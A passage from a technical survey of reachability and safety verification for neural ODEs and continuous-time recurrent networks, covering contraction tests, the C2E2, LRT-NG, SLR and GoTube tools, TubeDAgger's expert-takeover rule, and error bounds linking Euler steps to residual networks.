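| Lipschitz constant, Euclidean norm | 2.41 | 17.7 |
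| Matrix measure, maximum norm | 1 | 0.74 |
| Matrix measure, Euclidean norm | −0.98 | 0.020 |
| True bounding box | | 0.019 |

In the maximum norm, the matrix measure is the largest row sum, with every entry except the diagonal one replaced by its absolute value. Here it is −1 + 2 = 1. Taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights, and the result is even looser than the 0.64 from the interval method.

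### Discrepancy functions in C2E2

The verification tool C2E2 is built on simulation and discrepancy functions. A discrepancy function bounds the distance between two trajectories and goes to zero as their starting points approach each other. Early versions of the method relied on the user to supply this function. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, automated it with the Euclidean matrix measure. For each ball of starting states, the procedure is as follows:

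1. Simulate the trajectory from the centre with a validated solver, which returns a small set Rᵢ for each time point.
2. Take the convex hull of Rᵢ₋₁ and Rᵢ and enlarge it, using the Lipschitz constant. The result is a coarse enclosure S of all states during the step.
3. Compute the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian's symmetric part at the centre of S, and add a bound on how much it can vary over S. The sum b is the rate for this step.
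4. Add the simulation error to the radius and multiply by e^(bτ), where τ is the step length.

The coarse enclosure in item 2 affects only the range of Jacobians, so its looseness does not carry over directly to the next step. For the two-neuron network and a step of 0.1, S has a radius of 0.180. The rate over S is still −0.968, and the ball's radius shrinks from 0.141 to 0.128. After twenty such steps, it is just under 0.020.

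If the resulting tube misses the unsafe set U, the ball is safe. If the simulation's own enclosure lies inside U at some time, the system is unsafe. Otherwise the tool covers the ball with smaller ones and repeats the calculation. Fan and Mitra prove that this procedure stops with the correct answer whenever the system is unsafe or is safe with some margin.

The Euclidean norm can still be a bad choice for a rotating system. Fan and Mitra give the example x₁′ = 3x₂, x₂′ = −x₁, whose trajectories are ellipses. The symmetric part of its Jacobian has eigenvalues ±1, so the bound grows like e^t, or about 38-fold per turn. After a change of coordinates that turns the ellipses into circles, the bound does not grow. Converting back to the original coordinates multiplies the bound by the condition number of the transformation, here √3. If a tool changes coordinates repeatedly, these factors multiply,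 and twelve of them would make the ball 729 times too wide. Fan and Mitra therefore keep the same coordinates for several steps.

Islam, DeFrancisco and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans*, applied the method to a biological network. The roundworm *C. elegans* usually reverses when something taps its dish. Their model of this reflex has nine neurons with sigmoid synapses, and they wanted to know which electrical conductances lead to reversal, acceleration or no response. They rescaled each uncertain conductance and added it as a state variable with derivative zero.

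With one uncertain conductance, they proved reversal for rescaled values from 0.01 to 0.214 and acceleration from 0.63 to 1, but proved neither for the values in between. The reversal proof took about an hour and needed balls with a radius as small as 10⁻⁶. Covering the whole reversal range with balls of that size would take about 100,000 of them. With two uncertain conductances, they proved reversal only over a range 0.0005 wide, and with three, the range was 0.0001 wide.

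The added states may explain part of this difficulty. A constant parameter puts a zero on the diagonal of the Jacobian, so the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian's symmetric part is positive wherever the parameter influences a neuron. The balls therefore have to grow in the plain Euclidean norm, even if the neurons settle.

*A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) tightens the Jacobian bounds in simulation-based reachability by comparing each trajectory only with the simulated one, instead of bounding the distance between every pair. In the two-neuron network, comparing trajectories only with the resting state at the origin replaces the slopes s₁ and s₂ with the ratios tanh(u)/u, which vary less. This raises the guaranteed rate of convergence towards the origin from 0.07 to 0.48 in the box with half-width 2.

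### Contraction for unlimited time

If a network contracts at rate c everywhere, a ball of radius δ₀e^(−ct) around one simulated trajectory contains the reachable set at every time t. If the input vector can differ from the simulated one by up to v in the Euclidean norm, the ball's radius r instead satisfies r′ ≤ −cr + v and settles at or below v/c. For the two-neuron network with inputs of up to ±0.01 on each neuron, this gives an eventual radius of about 0.014, close to the 0.013 from linearisation.

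Fan and Mitra give a different formula for inputs, which is unsound when the rate is negative. It adds ½ to the rate and applies the decay over the whole step, even to inputs that arrive late. For x′ = −x + u, two trajectories with the same start and constant inputs 0 and 1 are 0.63 apart after one unit of time, but the formula gives a bound of only 0.61.

Several groups have derived conditions on the weights that guarantee contraction. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2021) uses weighted versions of the maximum norm and of the sum of absolute values. When all time constants are 1 and the activation slopes lie between 0 and 1, the network is contracting if all eigenvalues of a modified weight matrix have real parts below 1. This matrix keeps the self-connections as they are and replaces every other weight by its absolute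 value. Finding the best weights for the norm takes a sequence of linear programs, which stays practical for large networks. The theory also covers activation functions with kinks, such as ReLU.

*Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Monotone and Positive Systems* (2021), by Jafarpour, Davydov and Bullo, studies contraction in monotone systems and applies the results to Hopfield networks, which have the same equations as the CTRNN. A network is monotone if no neuron inhibits another. The weights between neurons are then nonnegative, so the test loses no sign information by taking their absolute values.

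For networks with mixed signs, Euclidean norms can do better. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) proves contraction for symmetric weight matrices whose eigenvalues are all below 1/g, where g is the largest activation slope. Neurons that inhibit themselves strongly can still pass this test, because negative self-connections lower the eigenvalues. Two neurons that strongly inhibit each other fail it, because weights of −w in both directions give the eigenvalues w and −w. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, cover general weight matrices with a linear matrix inequality, a type of condition that standard optimisation software can check. Let P be a positive definite matrix that defines the norm and Q a positive diagonal matrix. The CTRNN with time constants 1 contracts at rate c if the block matrix with rows

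(−2(1 − c)P, PW + Q) and (WᵀP + Q, −2Q)

has no positive eigenvalue.

For two neurons that influence each other with weights −w and w, choosing P = I and Q = wI gives the rate c = 1 − w/2. The two-neuron network has w = 2, so this rate is exactly zero. The global test gives such a low rate because it has to cover all states, including those where u₁ = 0 and u₂ is very large. There the slopes are 1 and almost 0, so μ is barely negative. All the network's trajectories still converge, and within the box of half-width 2 the rate is at least 0.07.

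| Test, with tanh | Weights −w and w | Both weights w |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values (Davydov and colleagues) | w < 1 | w < 1 |
| Matrix inequality (Gokhale and colleagues) | w < 2 | w < 1 |
| All trajectories converge to one resting state | every w | w ≤ 1 |

With the sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4, the two tests allow weights four times as large.

The gap in the middle column comes partly from a limit of fixed norms, not just from the software. Gokhale and colleagues give a counterexample with weights of size 4. For a norm defined by P to shrink under every combination of slopes, P would need p₂₂ > 4p₁₁ and p₁₁ > 4p₂₂, which is impossible. Yet the tanh network with these weights has a single resting state that attracts every trajectory. In any fixed norm of this kind, two trajectories can move apart for a while on their way there. A local calculation can still prove contraction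 near the origin, where the slopes are almost equal. In the ball of radius 0.141, the network with w = 4 contracts at a rate of at least 0.96.

Contraction rules out much of what makes recurrent networks useful. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, note that a contracting system without time-varying inputs has exactly one resting state, and every trajectory converges to it exponentially fast. A network that stores a memory by settling into one of several states therefore cannot be contracting. A contracting network also cannot oscillate by itself, because two states at different points of a cycle never merge. It cannot be chaotic either, because chaos requires nearby trajectories to separate. It can still oscillate in response to a periodic input, and Davydov and colleagues point out that all its trajectories then approach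 the same periodic motion.

When a network controls a machine, the test has to cover both. Standard theorems about connected systems require each part to be contracting by itself. Gokhale and colleagues explain that this requirement rules out machines that are unstable without control, such as a cart with an upright pole.

Where contraction is acceptable, training can enforce it. Gokhale and colleagues give a formula with unconstrained parameters that produces exactly the weight matrices that satisfy one of their contraction conditions. *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis* (2025) derives contraction conditions for neural ODEs with one or several layers. Over a limited time, ball methods also work without contraction. If trajectories separate, the ball's radius grows, but the enclosure is useful while the radius is small enough.

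### From LRT to LRT-NG

*Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2017) uses the stretching factor in a tool called LRT. The term "Lagrangian" comes from continuum mechanics, where it refers to following the particles of a body as it deforms. C2E2 bounds the rate of separation in each step and multiplies the results, but LRT accumulates F over time before taking its norm, so stretching in one step can cancel against squeezing in another. In the elliptical example above, the exact F never stretches a distance by more than √3, while the bound from the Euclidean matrix measure grows exponentially.

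LRT encloses the states at time tᵢ in the ellipsoid ‖Aᵢ(x − xᵢ)‖ ≤ δᵢ, where the matrix Aᵢ sets the shape, xᵢ is the centre and δᵢ is the radius in the coordinates defined by Aᵢ. With this change of coordinates, the stretching factor becomes the norm of AᵢFA₀⁻¹. LRT computes these sets at discrete times. Cyranka and colleagues also prove a version for all times in between, which requires an enclosure of F over the whole interval.

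*Lagrangian Reachtubes* (Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues, 2020) presented LRT-NG, a successor to LRT that differs in how it chooses the ellipsoid's shape, encloses the states and handles the error of the centre.

**The shape.** LRT-NG sets Aᵢ = A₀Fᵢ⁻¹, where Fᵢ is the gradient for the trajectory from the centre. The inverse always exists, because the flow can run backwards. To see why this choice gives the smallest volume, ignore for the moment that F varies over the ball. The ellipsoid's volume is a constant times δᵢⁿ/det Aᵢ, taking all determinants as positive, and δᵢ = Λδ₀ with Λ = ‖AᵢFᵢA₀⁻¹‖. The largest singular value of an n × n matrix, raised to the power n, is at least the absolute value of its determinant. Hence

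Λⁿ ≥ det Aᵢ · det Fᵢ / det A₀,

and the volume is at least the same constant times δ₀ⁿ det Fᵢ/det A₀, whatever Aᵢ is. With Aᵢ = A₀Fᵢ⁻¹, the matrix AᵢFᵢA₀⁻¹ is the identity. Then Λ = 1, and the volume equals this lower bound.

The resulting ellipsoid is the image of the starting ball under the linearised flow. If the flow stretches one direction tenfold and squeezes the other tenfold, the smallest circle enclosing the resulting ellipse has 100 times its area. The earlier tool minimised the stretching factor, which Gruenbacher and colleagues call "a correct result for the wrong optimization problem". The factor can be small in coordinates that describe a large ellipsoid, and it is then of little use.

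In the two-neuron network, Fᵢ is almost a rotation combined with shrinking, so the best ellipsoid is almost a ball and the formula helps little. It helps more in networks that shrink some directions much faster than others. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) goes further by optimising how the shape of a norm ball changes along the trajectory.

**The intersection.** The proof uses the gradient at the centre, but the tool has to allow for every gradient in the ball. Suppose, as before, F stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and squeezes the other by a factor of 10, and each of its four entries is uncertain by ±0.05. In the ellipsoid's coordinates, the uncertainty in the squeezed direction is ten times larger, and Λ rises from 1 to as much as 1.63. The ellipse then extends to 16 times the starting radius along its long axis, although a Euclidean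 ball of 10.1 times the starting radius also contains all the states. LRT-NG therefore computes both sets and uses their intersection, which is sound because each contains the reachable set. It encloses the intersection in a box and bounds the Jacobian over that box for the next step. A smaller box gives tighter gradient bounds, which keep all later sets smaller.

**The centre.** A validated solver returns a small box around the centre's true position. LRT passed this box on to the next step, where wrapping enlarged it. LRT-NG restarts from the box's midpoint and adds the possible error to the radius:

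σᵢ = Λᵢ₋₁,ᵢ σᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ,  δᵢ = Λδ₀ + σᵢ.

Here εᵢ is the new integration error, and Λᵢ₋₁,ᵢ is the one-step stretching factor close to the centre. Earlier errors grow or shrink with the flow. In the two-neuron network with steps of 0.1, each step multiplies distances by 0.905. If each step adds an error of 10⁻⁶, the total error in ordinary coordinates never exceeds about 10⁻⁵.

### Intervals and very small steps

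LRT-NG still integrates the variational equation with intervals, although it no longer passes a box for the centre from step to step. It must enclose F for every starting state in the ball, so each of the n² entries is an interval. The Jacobian is also an interval matrix, because the slopes of the activation functions vary over the box around the current set. To find an upper bound on the norm of an interval matrix, the tool runs several published algorithms and keeps the tightest result.

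Wrapping therefore also affects the computation of the gradient F. If a tool integrated F for the two-neuron network with plain interval arithmetic, the widths of its entries would grow like e^t, while F itself shrinks like e^(−t). LRT-NG counters this with Lohner's method, which expresses the errors in rotating coordinates, much like the preconditioning of Taylor models. Even so, a wider set gives a wider range of slopes, which widens the enclosure of F and then the next set, and this feedback can make the reachtube blow up.

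The step sizes in Gruenbacher and colleagues' experiments vary widely. They used 0.01 for a robot arm and several small oscillators, and 10⁻⁴ for a quadcopter with 17 states. For eight-neuron networks balancing a pole on a cart, they used 10⁻⁵ with a neural ODE (100,000 steps per unit of time) and 10⁻⁶ with a liquid time-constant network (a million steps).

They do not explain these values, but they name high-dimensional stiff dynamics as a remaining problem for conservative methods. In a stiff system, some quantities change much faster than others, and the fastest one limits the step size. Large weights and short time constants have this effect. The liquid network's equations also divide by a trained capacitance, so a small capacitance makes a neuron change faster.

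The tiny starting sets, with a radius of 10⁻⁴ in both cart-pole experiments, probably add to the problem. If a trajectory's second derivative is 10, a first-order method with steps of 0.01 can make an error of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per step, five times the starting radius. With steps of 10⁻⁵ the error per step is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which adds up to half the starting radius over one unit of time, even if the flow does not stretch the errors. A higher-order method reduces this error, but LRT-NG stops at order four because Gruenbacher and colleagues found that higher orders were slower and had considerable wrapping error. They suggested stochastic methods as a complement for large neural controllers.

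## Statistical bounds from sampled trajectories

A statistical method simulates trajectories from randomly chosen starting states and calculates the probability that the sample missed the worst one, whereas LRT-NG encloses all trajectories at once. Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR) in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*.

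### A search over the surface of the ball

Let d(x) be the distance at time t between the trajectory from x and the trajectory from the centre of the starting ball. SLR measures this distance in the coordinates of LRT-NG's ellipsoid. The radius it needs at time t is the largest value of d over the ball. Because the flow maps boundary to boundary, this maximum lies on the ball's surface. For each time t, SLR searches for it as follows:

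1. Pick a random point on the surface.
2. If no earlier cap contains the point, follow the gradient of d uphill to a local maximum.
3. Let D be the largest distance found so far.
4. Around each visited point x, draw a cap of radius r = (μD − d(x))/λ. Here μ > 1 is a tolerance that the user chooses, and λ is an upper bound on the stretching factor within the cap.
5. Stop when the caps contain the worst starting point with probability at least 1 − γ. Otherwise return to item 1.

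Within a cap, d exceeds d(x) by at most λr, so it stays at or below μD. Climbing to local maxima speeds up the search because it can raise D, which enlarges every cap. SLR gets the gradient for this climb by solving the variational equation forwards together with the trajectory.

Every search starts from time 0, so errors do not build up from one time to the next, and the searches can run in parallel. Wrapping still makes the bound λ too large, because SLR computes it by integrating the variational equation with intervals. A larger λ shrinks the caps, so the search needs more samples, but the final set does not get wider.

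In the two-neuron network, the ball around the starting square has radius 0.141. At t = 1, the points that started on its surface are all about 0.052 from the origin, with distances that differ by less than 0.1 per cent, so a single sample gives almost the maximum distance. With μ = 1.1 and λ = 0.375 (the bound from the matrix measure), that sample's cap has radius 0.014, about a tenth of the ball's radius. The other samples are needed only to rule out a larger distance elsewhere.

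### What the confidence refers to

SLR's guarantee is

Pr(μD ≥ largest value of d) ≥ 1 − γ.

The probability is over the random points that the algorithm draws, so with γ = 0.05, at least 95 out of 100 independent runs should return a radius that covers every starting state. The guarantee does not mean that 95 per cent of the trajectories stay inside the set. It applies to the radius μD, although the last line of the SLR pseudocode returns D.

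Many other sampling methods give results about the share of trajectories that a set contains. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that a set can miss very little probability and still be far from some reachable states. In the two-neuron network, a set that contains 99.9 per cent of the trajectories could leave out all the rare ones that reach u₁ ≥ 0.105.

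A guarantee for the set at each time does not imply the same guarantee for the whole reachtube, although Gruenbacher and colleagues state that it "holds also for the whole Reachtube" because the reachtube is a series of such sets. If each of k sets fails with probability γ and SLR draws new samples for each, all k are correct with probability (1 − γ)ᵏ. For γ = 0.05, that is 60 per cent for 10 steps and 0.6 per cent for 100. If the steps share their samples, the failures may coincide and the probability may be higher, but the only general lower bound is 1 − kγ, which for γ = 0.05 is zero or less from 20 steps onwards.

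Dividing γ by k guarantees a confidence of 1 − γ for all k sets together. This requires relatively little computation because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ. For 100 steps and γ = 0.05, each step needs about 2.5 times as many samples as it would without the division. The guarantee still covers only the k chosen times, not the states in between.

### The number of samples

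A random point on the surface lies within r of the worst starting point with a probability p equal to the share of the surface that a cap of radius r covers. After N samples, the chance that none is that close is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to γ gives

N = ln γ / ln(1 − p),  with p ≈ Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ((n + 1)/2)) · (ρ/δ₀)ⁿ⁻¹.

Here Γ is the gamma function, δ₀ is the radius of the starting ball, r is the smallest cap radius that can occur, and ρ = r√(1 − (r/2δ₀)²) is slightly smaller than r. Since D is at most λδ₀, the cap around the farthest point found has a radius of at most (μ − 1)δ₀. The cap radius is therefore at most one tenth of the ball's radius for a tolerance of 1.1, and at most one half for a tolerance of 1.5. The table assumes the best case, in which the caps have these maximum radii, and uses γ = 0.05.

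| States | Samples, μ = 1.1 | Samples, μ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 18 |
| 5 | 160,000 | 290 |
| 12 | 2.6 × 10¹² | 74,000 |
| 16 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 million |

In two dimensions, random sampling is unnecessary, because 32 evenly spaced caps with one tenth of the circle's radius are certain to cover it. In 12 dimensions, a computer that simulates a million trajectories per second would need a month for each time step, and about 2,000 times as long if λ is twice as large as necessary. The larger tolerance makes the calculation feasible, but the ball can then have 130 times the smallest possible volume, compared with 3 times for μ = 1.1. Gruenbacher and colleagues suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it only if the ball overlaps the unsafe set U.

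These numbers are upper limits. The search often finds the maximum much sooner, as it does in the two-neuron network, but certifying that it has found the maximum requires either more samples or more knowledge of the flow.

Liu and colleagues show that exponential growth is unavoidable for a related problem, in which a method must reconstruct the reachable set to within a distance r everywhere from only the end states of independent random trajectories. For every such method, there is a system with Lipschitz constant L on which it needs on the order of (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ samples. With n = 12 and L = 1, each additional unit of time multiplies that number by about 160,000, and halving r multiplies it by 4,096.

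The theorem doesn't apply directly to SLR, which needs only one radius and also uses derivatives and the choice of starting points. It describes the worst case over all systems with a given L, but trajectories in the two-neuron network converge, so sampling there gets no harder with time.

Choosing starting points with a targeted search makes the error fall faster as samples are added, but it still falls more slowly in higher dimensions. Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints and compared uniform sampling with a method that searches for extreme end states. Their fitted error curves imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many uniform samples for the arm with four state variables and 65 times as many for the arm with eight. With the targeted search, the factors are 7 and 23.

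### GoTube

SLR began as theory without an implementation. When Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, programmed it, the running time got out of hand even for a simple model of a car. They blamed the interval calculation of λ, the gradient search and the large number of trajectories. Their tool GoTube drops the first two and handles the third by simulating large batches in parallel on a graphics processor. It proceeds as follows:

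1. Draw a batch of random points on the surface of the starting ball.
2. Move the centre and all samples forward to the next time with an ordinary numerical solver.
3. Find the largest distance D, and compute the stretching factor λₓ for each sample x from the variational equation.
4. Estimate Δλ, a bound on how quickly the stretching factor changes between neighbouring starting points.
5. Give each sample a cap whose radius r solves λₓr + Δλ·r² = μD − d(x).
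6. If the caps do not yet give the required confidence, add another batch. Otherwise return a ball of radius μD and go on to the next time.

Unlike SLR, GoTube keeps its samples from one time to the next, so it does not have to simulate them again from the start.

To estimate Δλ, GoTube takes random pairs of starting points and divides the difference between each pair's stretching factors by the distance between the points. It then takes the largest quotient from each of many groups of pairs and fits an extreme-value distribution, the standard family for maxima of many random quantities. It lowers the fitted curve to allow for sampling error and any mismatch with the data, then uses a high quantile as Δλ. A poor fit therefore makes Δλ larger but doesn't invalidate it. With γ = 0.05, the formula gives a finite Δλ only if there are at least about 2,900 groups.

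The resulting bound holds with high probability for a random pair of points, but GoTube applies it to the worst starting point, which is not random. Suppose the worst point lies in a region that covers a millionth of the surface, where the stretching factor rises steeply. Then 20,000 samples would probably all miss the region, and Δλ would be too small there. GoTube therefore assumes that the flow near the worst point behaves much as it does elsewhere. SLR doesn't need this assumption, because its interval bound covers every point in the cap.

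The preprint of *GoTube*, by Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, states the guarantee for the largest distance over the whole ball. The conference version states it only for the largest distance among m points of the ball, for any finite m. If those points are random, like the pairs in the preprint's proof, the guarantee predicts the results of further simulations but does not bound the worst case.

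### Large caps in the wrong place

Another problem is how GoTube computes its confidence from the caps. It treats the share of the surface that a cap covers as the probability that the cap contains the worst point. This would be correct if a cap's size were independent of its position, but samples with a small d(x) get the largest caps and tend to lie far from the worst point.

Suppose a linear flow in 12 dimensions stretches one direction and shrinks all the others to almost nothing, and μ = 1.1. Most random samples have only a small component in the stretched direction, so their caps are large, and after about 1,000 samples the formula gives a confidence of around 95 per cent. But the ball is large enough only if at least one of them lies within about 25 degrees of the stretched axis, which has a probability of about 2 per cent. In a typical run, the ball's radius would be about 10 per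 cent too small.

SLR uses the same formula, but in this example its gradient search would find the maximum immediately. Measuring distance in the ellipsoid's coordinates would also avoid the error, because all surface points would have the same distance. But the caps would all be small, so the formula would again require 2.6 × 10¹² samples. The large caps probably help explain how GoTube can finish on networks with 12 or 16 states.

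This error does not affect the sample numbers in the table, which assume the smallest cap everywhere. A version of GoTube that used the smallest cap would avoid the error but would need a much larger tolerance in high dimensions.

### Formal guarantees and tubes that blow up

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, who developed NNVODE, object that SLR and GoTube provide only stochastic bounds, so "there are no formal guarantees on the derived results". They are right by the definition of soundness used for the other tools, because a statistical tube can leave out reachable states without warning. Running the tool again reduces that risk but does not eliminate it.

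GoTube computes the trajectories of the centre and the samples without validated error bounds, so the confidence 1 − γ does not account for numerical solver error. The tolerance μ usually leaves a margin larger than this error. In the two-neuron network with μ = 1.1, the margin (μ − 1)D is 0.005 at t = 1, far more than a typical solver error. But the margin shrinks with the set, and by t = 10 it is 6 × 10⁻⁷. A solver with an absolute error of 10⁻⁶ could then invalidate the bound. As with TNODEV, a validated solver would fix this.

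Gruenbacher and colleagues reply that deterministic tools often return nothing useful. They took a 1-second test in which a CTRNN balances a pole on a cart and extended it to 10 seconds. GoTube completed both versions, LRT-NG completed only the shorter one, and Flow* and two other deterministic tools failed on both.

This is a good argument for having a statistical tool, but the tool's result is still not a proof. The argument also depends on which deterministic tools one tries, since JuliaReach and NNVODE both completed a cart-pole model in the tests by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. A sensible use of GoTube is to find out how close the reachable set probably comes to U before spending hours on a deterministic calculation.

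### Deciding when an expert takes over

For some applications, a good estimate of where trajectories usually go matters more than a proof. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses GoTube in imitation learning, where a new controller, the learner, copies an expert. The learner controls the robot for part of the training, and the expert takes over when the learner struggles. An earlier method, LazyDAgger, trains a separate classifier to predict when the expert needs to take over.

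TubeDAgger replaces the classifier with a tube that it computes once, before training, around the expert's trajectories. At each moment, it divides the robot's distance from the tube's centre by the tube's radius. The expert takes over when this ratio exceeds an upper threshold, such as 0.8, and hands back control when it falls below a lower one, such as 0.5. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. The learner can thus act differently from the expert as long as it stays in states the expert would visit.

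Lemmel and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with five runs per setting. The table gives the median final reward and the mean number of switches between learner and expert before the learner could solve the task alone.

| Task | Reward, LazyDAgger | Reward, TubeDAgger | Switches, LazyDAgger | Switches, TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 8,013 | 7,740 | 242 | 187 |
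| Running "half-cheetah" | 10,197 | 9,135 | 536 | 84 |
| Double pendulum | 8,651 | 9,360 | 2,327 | 0 |
| Single pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,426 | 32 |

TubeDAgger needed fewer switches in every task, although its reward on the half-cheetah was about 10 per cent lower. An appendix table gives quite different switch counts but also favours TubeDAgger on these four tasks. Lemmel and colleagues write that the thresholds do not need tuning for each task, but a bad choice can ruin the result. With thresholds of 0.9 and 1, the median reward on the half-cheetah was −340, compared with 7,338 for 0.5 and 0.8.

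The method also requires tracking how far into the task the robot is, because the tube's centre and radius change over time. Computing a tube took between ten minutes and three hours. If the tube is too narrow, the expert does nearly everything, and if it is too wide, the learner gets too little correction.

The tubes used γ = 0.2, which is a weak confidence even for a single time step. The main text gives μ = 1.1, but the appendix lists μ = 1.0. GoTube's theorem does not hold for μ = 1.0 because the cap around the farthest sample then has radius zero. Neither problem matters much for choosing when to switch to the expert, since a slightly wrong tube only makes the switch too early or too late.

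Lemmel and colleagues propose a safety guarantee in their appendix. They compute a second tube for the trained learner and call the learner as safe as the expert with probability p if this tube lies inside the expert's. Their formula treats p as the probability that a trajectory stays in the tube at every time step, but GoTube's confidence is over the random samples and applies to only one time step. The argument also requires that the expert's tube not intersect U, the set of dangerous states, because that tube may contain dangerous states the expert never visits.

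## Discrete approximations and image classifiers

The deterministic methods in the earlier sections aim to enclose the exact solution of a network's differential equation, but the program that runs a neural ODE only approximates that solution with a numerical solver. A safety proof about the exact solution therefore doesn't automatically cover the solver's output, or vice versa.

Whether the exact solution or the solver's output matters depends on the use. If the equations describe a physical process, the exact solution models it better. An image classifier's label, however, depends on the solver's output. Training also ties the weights to the solver, and *GradRepair-ODE* (2026) points out that solver error affects the gradient the optimiser receives. Some theory also concerns the computed sequence. For example, the hardness theorem of Bournez and colleagues for neural ODEs covers the steps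 of a splitting method rather than the exact flow.

### One Euler step

Euler's method with a single step of length 1 turns the starting state u into u + f(u), where f is the right-hand side. This is exactly a residual network with one block. For the two-neuron network, the step turns the starting square by 90 degrees and doubles its size, whereas the exact flow turns it by 115 degrees and shrinks it to about a third. Shorter steps bring the two together:

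| Euler steps up to t = 1 | Half-side of the square | Turned by | Largest error | Standard bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 90° | 0.18 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 127° | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 125° | 0.013 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 116° | 0.0011 | 0.022 |
| exact flow | 0.037 | 115° | | |

The last column is the bound (Kh/(2L))(e^(LT) − 1) from the discussion of what can be computed in principle, with T = 1, L = 3 and a second derivative of at most K = 0.7. The bound falls in proportion to the step size h, as the true error eventually does. It is roughly 10 to 20 times too large because it is calculated as if the flow magnified every error.

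### From a residual network to a neural ODE

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel use a bound on the Euler error to transfer a safety proof between a neural ODE and a ResNet in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (2025). Sayed says in an AIhub interview, *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026), that the motive was that tools for verifying ordinary networks already exist, so their results could carry over to neural ODEs.

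The derivation starts from Taylor's theorem. The first derivative of a trajectory x(t) is f(x), and by the chain rule the second is f′(x)f(x), where f′ is the Jacobian. Stopping the expansion after the first derivative gives

x(1) = u + f(u) + ½ f′(x(t\*)) f(x(t\*))

for some unknown time t\* between 0 and 1. The first two terms are the residual network's output, so the last one is the difference between the models. Since t\* is unknown, the method bounds this term over every state that the trajectories can visit:

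1. Enclose the reachtube of the neural ODE from t = 0 to t = 1.
2. Compute a set E that contains ½f′(x)f(x) for every x in the tube.
3. Enclose the outputs of the residual network.
4. Add E to that enclosure by a Minkowski sum. If the result lies in the safe set, the neural ODE is safe. Otherwise the check is inconclusive.

To verify the residual network instead, items 3 and 4 start from the neural ODE's final set and add the negatives of the points in E.

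The formula needs a small correction for networks with several neurons. Taylor's theorem gives a separate t\* for each neuron, so the true difference need not equal ½f′f at any single point of the trajectory. In the two-neuron network, ½f′f traces a spiral, and the difference is a weighted average of points on the spiral that does not itself lie on it. Using a box for E avoids the problem because a box bounds each neuron separately. Sayed and colleagues use a box in their experiment, so its result is still valid.

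A bigger limitation is that both directions start from the neural ODE's own reachtube. Any tool that computes the tube also encloses the final set, which is all a direct safety proof needs. In the two-neuron network, E is a box of half-width 0.35. Adding it to the residual network's output gives a bound of 0.55 on each neuron at t = 1, although we already know from the tube that neither neuron exceeds about 0.108 at any time.

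Using an Euler step and bounding its error can give a tighter bound if the tube is coarse and the step is short. A quick calculation shows that both neurons stay within 0.15 of zero over the first 0.1 units of time. Bounding the Euler error over that box and adding it to the Euler step tightens the bound at t = 0.1 to 0.115. Validated solvers for differential equations work similarly, usually with more terms of the Taylor series.

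### The fixed-point attractor example

Sayed and colleagues tested the method on the fixed-point attractor benchmark. The first two neurons started in [0.45, 0.55] and [0.72, 0.88], and had to lie in [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.85] at t = 1. CORA enclosed the tube in 20 pieces, and the box around all 20 error sets bounded the difference between the models by 0.064 in each coordinate. With this bound, the output set of either model was enough to prove the other safe. The error term was necessary because some simulated outputs of the neural ODE lay outside the residual network's output set.

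For comparison, they adapted an error bound that Sander, Ablin and Peyré published in 2022. The adapted bound was 0.64, which was too large to prove either model safe. Its error set has about 16 million times the volume of their own set.

Most of that difference arises because the older bound is designed for many steps but is applied here to one. It multiplies the largest possible value of ½f′f by (e^L − 1)/L, which is about 10 for this network, whose Lipschitz constant L is 3.62. This factor is unnecessary for a single step because there are no earlier errors to magnify. Removing it reduces the volume about 100,000-fold in five dimensions. The remaining factor of about 160 comes from fitting the box to each coordinate.

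The benchmark is also an easy case for a single Euler step because the state changes slowly. From the centre of the starting set, the step moves the first neuron by only about 0.10 and the second by 0.24. A faster network would need several residual blocks, and the growth of errors from one block to the next would matter. Sayed and colleagues leave ReLU and networks with several different blocks to future work.

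### Adaptive solvers

Neural ODEs often run with an adaptive solver, which adjusts its step size during the computation. At each step, the solver computes two approximations of different accuracy and uses their difference as an error estimate. It rejects the step and tries a shorter one if the estimate exceeds the tolerance, and lengthens the next step if the estimate is far below it.

The steps therefore depend on the input. Suppose a solver for the two-neuron network compares Euler's method with Heun's, a second-order method, and tolerates a total difference of 0.05 over both neurons. With an initial step of 0.5, the standard rule changes the step to 0.38 for the starting point (0.1, 0), to 0.53 for (0.05, 0) and to 1.20 for (0.01, 0). Across the whole starting square, the step sizes form a continuous range. A verifier for feed-forward networks can't handle that, because it needs a fixed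 sequence of operations. It can handle a solver with a fixed step size, which unrolls into an ordinary deep network.

Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, solved this by changing the solver. Their controlled adaptive solver can only multiply the step size by a whole number α, keep it, or divide it by α. They used α = 2. Let δ be the error estimate divided by the tolerance, and p the solver's order:

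- If δ is at most 2^(−p), the solver accepts the step and doubles the next one.
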